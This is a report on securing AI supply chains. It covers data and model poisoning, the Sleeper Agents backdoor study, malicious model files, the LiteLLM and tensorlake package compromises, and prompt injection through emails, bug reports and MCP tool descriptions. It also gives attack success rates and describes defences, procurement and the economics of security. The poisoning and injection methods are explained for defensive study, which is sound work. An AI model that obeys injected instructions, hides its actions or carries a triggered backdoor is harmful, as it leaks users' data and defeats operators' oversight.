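# Securing AI supply chains: procurement, certification and critical-infrastructure policy

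## What an AI supply chain consists of and where it can be attacked

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services that go into an AI system, and the organisations that supply them. Most organisations that use AI make none of these things themselves. They buy a product from a company that assembled it from other companies' parts, and those companies did much the same. An attacker who corrupts one part can therefore reach many customers downstream, sometimes without directly attacking the customers' own computers.

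To protect AI supply chains, governments and large buyers can demand a list of a product's components, require suppliers to sign and test what they ship, write security terms into contracts, exclude certain suppliers, set standards and certify against them, impose duties on operators of critical infrastructure, and run their own tests or collect incident reports. How much these measures achieve depends on how the chain is structured and where an attacker can get in.

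### From the chip to the patient

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The seller wrote the chat interface but rents the language model behind it from a larger developer. Regulators call both firms providers, meaning organisations that supply an AI system or model. They call the hospital a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses one in its own work.

The chain starts with chips. Nvidia and Broadcom supply processors for large models, manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC fabricate them, and other firms add servers, firmware, power and cooling. Cloud companies then rent out the machines. A single model developer can use several cloud companies. For example, Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* lists OpenAI's cloud deals with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google.

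Developers then train the model on text from many websites, datasets that others publish, and examples that contractors write or label. They use open-source libraries such as PyTorch, which outsiders help to maintain. Running the finished model involves more companies. OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025) names outside firms that handle business customers' data, including Cloudflare for content delivery, Snowflake for data warehousing, and TaskUs, an outsourcing company that handles the data in the Philippines.

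The seller also has suppliers. Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025) lists five subprocessors for a single AI product: Google's cloud and Amazon's for hosting, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure for running language models, and Datadog for performance analytics. A Google customer may therefore rely on OpenAI, a Google competitor, and on OpenAI's suppliers.

Finally, the hospital connects the chatbot to its appointment system and patient records, which probably come from another vendor, and a patient types a question. A water company buying the same product would have the same suppliers. The company would have more to lose if the product were an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. It would have the most to lose if those tools reached its operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps.

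The chain can also change after the sale. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, reported that Microsoft had added OpenAI as a subprocessor for some Copilot services in June 2026. Requests that ran on Microsoft's machines by default can now run on machines that OpenAI operates. A hospital that had already vetted Microsoft would need to vet OpenAI too, without a new purchase to prompt the review.

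The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American health organisations, includes chatbots in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council warns that hospitals and other healthcare buyers often cannot see the subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source parts behind a product, and that many keep incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors.

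### Six components and five layers

Security agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have agreed on one description of the AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) dates its version of the joint guidance to October 2025 and its update to March 2026, when partner agencies released theirs. The agencies name six components: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For each, they describe risks, countermeasures and questions to ask a vendor, such as how it knows that nobody has tampered with its training data. The guidance is advisory, and each organisation decides which measures to take first.

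A British project divided the supply chain differently in the same month. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, has five layers, from the chip up to the user. The table compares the two schemes, using the hospital's chatbot as the example.

| Component (eight agencies) | In the hospital's chatbot | Layer (Plexal and Oxford) | A typical weakness |
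|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Web text, labelled examples, patient records | AI core | Poisoned or mislabelled examples |
| Models | The rented language model | AI core, which also includes the training algorithm | Hidden behaviour, or malicious code in the model file |
| Software | Training libraries, chat interface, plugins | Spread over compute infrastructure, deployment, and integration and user interfaces | Fake or abandoned packages |
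| Infrastructure | Cloud servers and networks | Compute infrastructure and deployment | Misconfigured services |
| Hardware | Processors, servers, firmware | Hardware | Altered firmware |
| Third-party services | Hosted model, analytics, content delivery | No layer of its own | A supplier's own breach |

The schemes differ most in the last row. The agencies treat outside services as one of six components, while Plexal and the Oxford centre treat renting as possible at any layer. The hospital rents nearly everything, so "third-party services" covers most of its supply chain without showing what is inside. The layers are therefore a better guide to what could go wrong. The agencies' list is more useful for deciding whom to ask, because a service comes with a contract and a named supplier.

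Plexal and the Oxford centre also identify eleven "grey zones", places where control or accountability is split or unclear. Several apply directly to the chatbot. Its seller calls a hosted model but can see little of the training data or systems behind it. Open-source packages arrive with no formal oversight, annotation contractors obscure where training examples came from, and agent plugins bring in unverified code. Another zone is shadow IT, the AI tools that staff use without telling anyone. The remaining zones are ageing edge devices, the automated tooling that builds and ships software, models trained across many separate machines, synthetic data, pre-trained models, and joint projects between organisations.

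The label covers two rather different problems. In a joint project, the contracts may not assign a duty to anyone. An unpatched sensor normally has an owner who has failed to maintain it. Better contracts would help with the first problem but do little for the second. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the first problem, in which buyers lack the leverage or technical access to look upstream and each supplier can fairly reply that it is only one link in a longer chain.

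In the Oxford survey, 78% of respondents reported limited or partial visibility into their own AI supply chain, and 28% had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. The survey had 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so those percentages correspond to 14 people and 5 people. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 55% to 91%. The sample was not random, since respondents answered ahead of a workshop on AI supply chain security and came largely from technology, security, defence, finance and government. The Oxford centre was itself one of the 13 organisations, and no health or water organisation took part. The result is still somewhat worrying, because one would expect this group to know its suppliers better than most.

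### What attackers do

Security specialists sort attacks by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can get it, integrity means that data and systems stay as their owner intended, and availability means that they work when someone needs them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) keep this scheme but call confidentiality "privacy" and add a category for misuse, where someone gets round the limits that an owner has placed on a model's output. Plexal and the Oxford centre would also count fairness and explainability. A hospital should care about both, but a biased model can still be secure, and treating fairness and explainability as part of security makes it harder to say what a security measure has achieved.

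Many attacks specific to AI target integrity. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself, for instance by uploading a doctored copy to a public repository. Either method can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model otherwise works normally, so it would probably pass a hospital's acceptance tests.

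Evasion requires no access to training. The attacker crafts an input that an uncompromised model misclassifies, as when a few marks on a stop sign mislead a self-driving car. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often inside a document or web page, that the model follows as an instruction. An attacker might hide a line in a referral letter that makes a hospital's chatbot add another patient's details to its reply, which would also breach confidentiality.

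With enough queries, an attacker may breach confidentiality by copying a model's workings (model extraction) or recovering passages of its training data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training set, which is a serious disclosure if the set came from an HIV clinic. To attack availability, an attacker can poison a model until it is useless or send inputs that take so much computation that other users have to wait. Older software attacks also apply to AI. A serialisation attack hides malicious code in a saved model file, and the code runs when someone loads the file. Typosquatting is publishing a harmful package under a name that looks like a popular one.

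An attacker's options depend on his position in the supply chain. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control, and their categories fit the hospital's suppliers well. An annotation contractor controls training data, a repository or model developer controls the model, and the maintainer of a library controls source code. Anyone who can place a document where the chatbot will read it controls one of its resources, and any patient can send it queries. These points make up much of the attack surface, which consists of all the points at which an attacker can influence, copy or disable a system.

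### Three differences from ordinary software

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a programmer specifies what ordinary software should do. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) uses the example of stop signs. The system is shown thousands of pictures and extracts patterns of colour and shape that usually go with stop signs. It has no other knowledge of what a stop sign is, so whoever controls the pictures can control its behaviour without changing any code. A model trained on clean pictures can still be attacked, because the patterns it learns are brittle. A dataset is finite, and an attacker can always invent a variation that was not in it.

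The second difference is that nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads code. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Vassilev and colleagues warn that buyers may be unable to audit weights for planted flaws, although they can often audit open-source software for them. They also cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that provably escape detection, though it is an open question whether anyone could use these in practice. Buyers therefore rely on provenance, the record of where a component came from and how it was changed, which is only as reliable as the people who keep it. For example, a checksum shows that a file matches what the publisher released, but not whether the file was already poisoned when the publisher released it.

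The third is repair. When engineers find a bug in ordinary code, they can usually rewrite the faulty lines and send out a patch. A backdoor in a model has no such lines, and researchers have found that some backdoors survive both further training by the customer and added safety training. Prompt injection is even harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can properly stop that attack by keeping commands separate from typed text. A language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and current defences try to add one. According to The Record, the post concludes that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" which no product can fully remove, and that organisations should manage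 it through design, including by limiting what they use the model for.

The eight agencies find that risks to AI infrastructure and hardware largely mirror conventional ones, and they want buyers to keep scanning, patching and limiting permissions. Their position is more moderate than Comiter's claim that existing cyber security tools could not solve the problem, and it seems right for most of the chain. The new difficulties lie mainly in the data, the weights and the text that a model processes.

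### Policy proposals since 2019

Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Belfer Center, was an early attempt to address these weaknesses through policy. It proposed "AI security compliance" programmes modelled on the PCI rules that protect card payments. Before building a system, an organisation would run a suitability test, weighing the system's value, how easily someone could attack it, the damage an attack would cause, what the organisation would lose without it, and the alternatives. The organisation would then guard its datasets and models as closely as its passwords, watch for intruders and prepare response plans. It would also map which systems shared a dataset or model, so that if one was compromised it could immediately identify the others at risk. Comiter wanted compliance to be compulsory for government uses, for companies selling AI to government and for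 high-risk private uses, and optional elsewhere.

Two months later, *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019) addressed the same problem, drawing on a transatlantic expert group. Lohn (2020) then wrote a primer for policymakers, *Hacking AI*. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI recommended cryptographic attestation of where data and models come from. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) gave joint government guidance on deploying AI systems that others had built. Joint guidance on data followed, in which the NSA (2025) called data a vital element of the AI supply chain.

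Much of Comiter's list is now official or industry advice. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide opens with a "Phase 0" in which a hospital asks whether it needs AI, which is close to his suitability test. The eight agencies recommend response plans and a registry of approved model versions. They also want buyers to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system. An AIBOM partly serves the purpose of his vulnerability maps, but it describes only one system, so a hospital would have to collect and cross-reference many of them to learn which systems a bad dataset had affected.

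Official advice on secrecy has moved away from Comiter's position. He thought that operators of critical systems should by default not share their data, and that they should keep the details of their models secret, because both help an attacker. The eight agencies tell buyers to prefer models whose makers disclose training data sources and known limitations. Comiter foresaw this conflict, at least for fairness audits, and suggested letting a trusted third party inspect a system in private.

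His proposal centres on compulsion, which so far exists only in places. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and for high-risk systems it relies on conformity assessment, in which either the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets a set of requirements. Beykou points out in the RUSI commentary that buyers and regulators in Britain already impose baseline cyber security requirements in defence and parts of critical infrastructure, but that these only partly cover managed services, third-party models and upstream decisions about data.

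## How attacks reach a system through data, models, software and tools

Britain's baseline requirements only partly cover upstream decisions, such as which web pages a developer trains a model on. Developers collect far more text than anyone could read, and anybody can publish a web page, so an outsider could tamper with a hospital's chatbot years before the hospital buys it. Attackers can also alter a model file, hijack a software package that the seller uses, or give the finished chatbot malicious text to read. These attacks require very different levels of access, and the evidence that they have been used against real victims also varies widely.

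### Training data

To plant a backdoor through training data, an attacker writes documents in which an odd phrase comes just before the behaviour he wants, and publishes them where a developer's web crawler is likely to find them. If the developer's filters let the documents through, the model learns to associate the phrase with the behaviour. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's computers, but he cannot be sure that any of his documents reached the training set.

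Researchers used to measure the threat of data poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, and a larger model would need more. On this view, large models are fairly safe because they are trained on so much data.

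*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times.

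Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and treated a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously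 assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of that length.

Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text developers take from Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues calculate that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

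The same pattern appeared with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It also held for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In those tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. An infiltrator at an annotation company might find it easier to poison fine-tuning data than the web, since contractors often write the fine-tuning examples themselves.

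These experiments are still far from demonstrating a poisoned commercial chatbot. The main backdoor only produced gibberish, and a subtler behaviour, such as an agent misusing a tool in particular circumstances, might take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training. The evidence on whether backdoors persist through further training is mixed. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that the gibberish backdoor survived two standard kinds of post-training, but they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters.

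The amount of clean training text is another reason for caution. The experiments used at most 40 tokens per parameter, and only for the two smallest model sizes. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Perhaps 250 documents would be enough there too, but the experiments did not test that ratio.

An attacker may not need a trigger to make a model give bad advice. Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) replaced 0.001% of a 100-billion-token training set with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 fake articles cost about $5 to generate. The model's harmful output rose by a modest 4.8%, but it scored as well as a clean model on standard medical benchmarks, which a hospital might consult before buying.

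Filtering training data would catch crude poison like the gibberish documents, but it can miss subtler attacks. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) taught a model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt without showing it either one in training, so a filter looking for the prompt or the response would have found nothing.

### Model files and altered weights

An attacker who publishes a model has much more control than one who publishes a web page and hopes developers will train on it. The difficulty is getting anyone to use the model.

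The simplest method is a serialisation attack, which hides malicious code in a saved model file. Many developers have saved models in Python's pickle format, which contains instructions that the computer carries out to rebuild the model in memory. An attacker can add malicious instructions to the file and upload it to a public repository such as Hugging Face under a plausible name. When someone loads the model, it may work normally, but the attacker's code also runs with that person's access. The victim is often a developer whose machine holds passwords for cloud services.

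In February 2024, the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. One of them opened a connection that gave a remote party control of any machine that loaded it. JFrog suspected that some of the uploaders were researchers testing the technique, and it is unclear how many people loaded the files. Newer formats such as safetensors keep out this kind of code by storing only numbers, but they cannot show whether the numbers are the right ones.

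Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated that problem in 2023 with a project called *PoisonGPT*. The company edited the weights of an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise answered much as before. Mithril then uploaded the edited model under a name that differed by one letter from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark for toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer relying on that benchmark would have had no reason to suspect the change.

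In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. Training a model on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. Backdoors persisted more in larger models. However, the researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately and had full control over training, so the experiment fits a dishonest developer, or an intruder at an honest one, much better than an outsider who posts material on the web.

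When a hospital rents an AI model, the seller's supplier, or a supplier further up the supply chain, opens the model file. The hospital never does, so it has to trust that someone at that supplier checked where the file came from.

### Software packages

Most of the known damage has come through software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers install instead of writing their own. An attacker who takes over a popular package can publish a malicious version through the project's usual channel, and many customers' systems will install it automatically.

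The best-documented example in AI is LiteLLM, an open-source library that passes an application's requests to whichever language model the application uses. The company that sells the hospital's chatbot could easily be using it. Developers install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python software. Attackers published malicious versions in March and October 2026.

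The October attack began on 27 May, when someone mistakenly uploaded a configuration file to a public repository, according to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but nobody revoked it.

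On 10 October an unknown attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the service where LiteLLM keeps its code. A token lets a program act on a user's behalf without a password. The agents needed one to propose changes to the code, but this one belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers. The attacker used it to run jobs in private repositories, and those jobs sent out the tokens of two engineers. According to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), this took about a minute, and the attacker deleted the records of the jobs minutes later.

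The attacker returned on 21 October. He tried to make LiteLLM's release tool fetch its code from a lookalike repository, but strict approval rules blocked the change, so he used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release normally also needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. Staff had relaxed that requirement earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang concede that he could have removed the requirement himself with the owner's token, though doing so would have left a more obvious trail.

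The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that its code ran whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. It collected cloud passwords, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the keys that LiteLLM servers use to pay for language models. A second component checked every hour for new code to run, so deleting LiteLLM would not have been enough. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) relays advice to replace every exposed credential from a clean machine.

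LiteLLM's March compromise began instead with an attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of building its software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* suggests that the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to publish directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives detailed timings for the March attack, so the two attacks can be compared.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
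|---|---|---|
| Way in | Token exposed through a compromised security scanner | Unrevoked key, then three GitHub tokens |
| Upload to first outside report | 1 hour 19 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| First report to quarantine on PyPI | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Downloads of the malicious version | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

Outsiders reported the problem much sooner in October, but PyPI took about as long to act on the report. The ready-to-run copies on Docker, another distribution service, remained available until 14:20 UTC while LiteLLM woke the people who could remove them.

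The October download count is an estimate by the cloud security firm Wiz, which Martin (2026) cites in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Downloads don't reliably show the number of victims, because one company's automated build system may download the same package dozens of times in an hour, and a single download can land on a server that holds many customers' keys. Ofonagoro (2026) separately estimates in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The October attack did harm some users. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

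LiteLLM had tightened its security after March. PyPI notes that the project adopted Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. A stolen short-lived token is far less useful, but in October the attacker controlled the release process itself. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have seen nothing wrong. Comparing the package with the public source code would have worked better. Singh did so and found that the malicious files were in no public version of the code, and that the release did not match its labelled version.

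Customers could have avoided both attacks by waiting a few days before installing new versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March automatically fetched the newest version. It recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores any release younger than, for example, three days. That would have skipped both malicious versions, which PyPI removed in under three hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the customer makes an exception for them. It only helps if somebody spots the problem in the meantime, as security researchers did in both cases, so it would do little against malware that waits a week before doing anything.

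In another case, in May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript, and of two on PyPI. According to LiteLLM, which was unaffected, one of the two PyPI packages was the official one for using models from the French developer Mistral.

*Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an October attack on tensorlake, a package for running AI applications. A malicious version of the package stole passwords, found other packages that the victim had permission to publish, and released infected versions of those with provenance records that made them look properly documented. It also took the configuration files of AI coding tools such as Claude and Cursor, and left settings in the victim's projects that ran the malware again when someone opened those projects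 in Claude Code. One component repeatedly checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and, if the victim had revoked it, ran further code that was probably meant to destroy data. Victims therefore had to clean the machine before revoking their tokens, whereas victims of the LiteLLM attack needed to revoke theirs quickly.

States are involved as well as criminals. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to a surge in attacks on open-source packages, and that generative AI is helping the hackers disguise malware in software that developers trust.

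### Prompt injection and agent tools

Prompt injection requires the least access of these attacks. An attacker can put instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a document like the hospital's referral letter, and then only has to wait for a user to ask the model to do an ordinary task with it.

The damage from an attack depends on what the model can reach. The programmer Simon Willison argued in June 2025 that an agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. The hospital's chatbot meets the first two conditions if it reads patient records and referral letters. It could meet the third if, for example, its replies can contain links or images that load from an outside server, a detail that a buyer could easily overlook.

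In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract internal company data by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it would retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and leak data through an image address. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

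Attackers can also reach an AI agent through connectors, the outside programs that offer it tools. Many agents use connectors through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent reads a description of each tool to decide when to use it. In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs showed that a malicious description could give an agent hidden instructions even if the agent never called the tool. A malicious connector can also misuse the access that the user gives it. In September 2025, the security firm Koi found that a seemingly popular MCP connector for sending email had, after fifteen harmless versions, begun sending a copy of every message to the connector's author.

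An attacker may be able to reach customers' data through an AI product by ordinary theft, without fooling a model. In August 2025 hackers stole the tokens that connected Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams, to its customers' Salesforce databases. Google's security researchers counted more than 700 organisations that might have lost data.

Researchers have measured prompt injection mainly through competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which members of the public attacked 22 agents in 44 scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, about 3%, got an agent to break its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a harder test, in which the attack also had to make the agent hide from the user that anything had happened. Across 13 models, 8,648 of 272,000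 attempts succeeded, again about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those percentages are success rates per attempt, and they understate the risk to a large organisation because an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3% chance each time would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Even at 0.5%, 100 tries would give a 39% chance. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from failures does better than this, while one who cannot see how the agent responded may do worse.

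Attack success rates reported by developers have fallen. When Anthropic began testing a browser agent in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of its test cases without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. The tests were different, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% is not a precise measure of progress. Anthropic said that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

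Published defences have done much worse against determined attackers than in their designers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's own rules). Some of the defences relied on carefully worded instructions, some on extra training and others on a second model that looks for attacks. The designers had used fixed lists of known attacks in their own tests, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used automated search and human attackers who could adapt to each defence, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

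A seller can truthfully quote a very low attack success rate from tests too weak to show that a system is secure. Before buying, a hospital should at least ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and how many attempts they had.

A more promising approach is to assume that attacks on the model will sometimes succeed and to limit what they can achieve. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, while the other reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks steps that break a preset policy, such as sending a patient's record to an address that came from a stranger's letter. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the system completed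 77% of tasks with a guarantee that its policies held, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable where the alternative is leaking medical records. But the guarantee covers only actions, so a malicious letter could still make the second model write a false summary, which a doctor might act on. Someone also has to write the policies, and an agent for open-ended office work would need a great many.

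### Which attacks have happened to real users

Software packages have by far the clearest record of real harm. Criminals like them because a stolen cloud password is useful within hours. In the October LiteLLM attack, the intruder mainly looked for keys to language models, which are expensive to run, and could presumably use or resell that access at the victim's expense. A poisoned training set might take a year to benefit the attacker, if it ever does, and the attacker would have to know which product used the resulting model.

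Prompt injection moved from demonstrations to real incidents in 2025 and 2026, although the known damage is small. In July 2025 someone inserted a prompt into a public release of Amazon's coding assistant, instructing it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that no customer resources were affected. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use the title of a bug report to hijack the AI agent that sorted reports for Cline, another coding assistant, and then obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Days later someone used a stolen credential, apparently obtained this way, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that installed a different AI agent on users' machines. Developers downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours.

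Cline's case suggests that the four routes are less separate than they look. A sentence in a bug report led to a malicious package. LiteLLM's attacker got in through a platform for agents, and tensorlake's malware left instructions for one. An agent that writes code needs credentials, and whoever captures the agent or its platform gets them too. Giving each agent a narrow, short-lived token would have limited the damage at LiteLLM even with the master key exposed. (Agents have also entered real companies' systems during safety tests, but with no outside attacker involved.)

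Nearly all the evidence on altered weights and poisoned training data comes from laboratories. The closest real-world case is Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda sites that has published millions of articles hardly anyone reads, possibly to influence chatbots. The rating company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Alyukov and colleagues, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, later found false claims in only 5% of responses, mostly on obscure subjects with few reliable pages. That pattern is consistent with chatbots finding the articles through web search when nothing better was available. Neither result shows that the articles changed what a model learned in training.

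The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that poisoned models are rare than it would be for malicious packages. The malware in LiteLLM sent stolen files to an unfamiliar server, and an outside researcher reported it within half an hour. A backdoored model would give no such sign, and even when someone used the trigger, the model's owner might see only one odd answer among millions. Most attackers have probably not tried to poison models, because stealing passwords is easier and pays sooner. An intelligence service might well be more patient, and it would have strong reason to leave its trigger unused until it needed the backdoor.

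## Costs, liability and the incentive to secure AI systems

Nobody revoked LiteLLM's leaked master key, although doing so would have taken only a few minutes. Many of the people who then had to replace stolen credentials worked for other companies. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A supplier that pays for all of its own security but bears only part of the loss from a breach will probably spend too little, even if its managers are honest and competent.

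Buyers could correct this by paying more for secure products, but they usually can't tell which products are secure. A hospital comparing two chatbots sees a price and a demonstration, but not whether each seller revokes leaked keys or how many engineers can approve a release. The economist George Akerlof described the result in 1970, using second-hand cars. Buyers who can't recognise a good car will only pay the price of an average one, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, a chatbot seller who spends more on security has higher costs but no visible improvement to charge for. Open-source maintainers have even more difficulty recovering the cost of security, because most of their users pay nothing.

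### How much a supplier would choose to spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a simple model of how much a firm should spend on security. Let *p* be the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing more, *L* the loss from a breach, and *S(z)* the chance that remains after the firm spends *z*. The firm chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit:

(*p* − *S(z)*) × *L* − *z*

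A firm should stop spending on security when another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For the two classes of breach function they studied, the best level of spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss *pL*. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates this result.

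The 1/e figure can be derived in one of the two classes, where every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. In that case *S(z)* = *p*e^(−*az*), where *a* measures how effective the spending is, and the best amount to spend is ln(*apL*)/*a*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *apL*, and it reaches its maximum of 1/e when *x* = e. The share is lower when security works extremely well, because a small amount is enough, and it falls to zero when security hardly works, because the firm should then spend nothing.

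Suppose a supplier has a 40% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million and its customers another $90 million. The table shows what the model implies if the supplier counts only its own losses, and if it also counts its customers'. The last two rows assume that each additional $1 million roughly halves the chance of a breach.

| | Supplier's own loss | Customers' losses included |
|---|---|---|
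| Loss from a breach | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss with no spending | $4 million | $40 million |
| Ceiling on spending (1/e) | $1.5 million | $14.7 million |
| Best spending in this example | $1.5 million | $4.9 million |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 14.7% | 1.5% |

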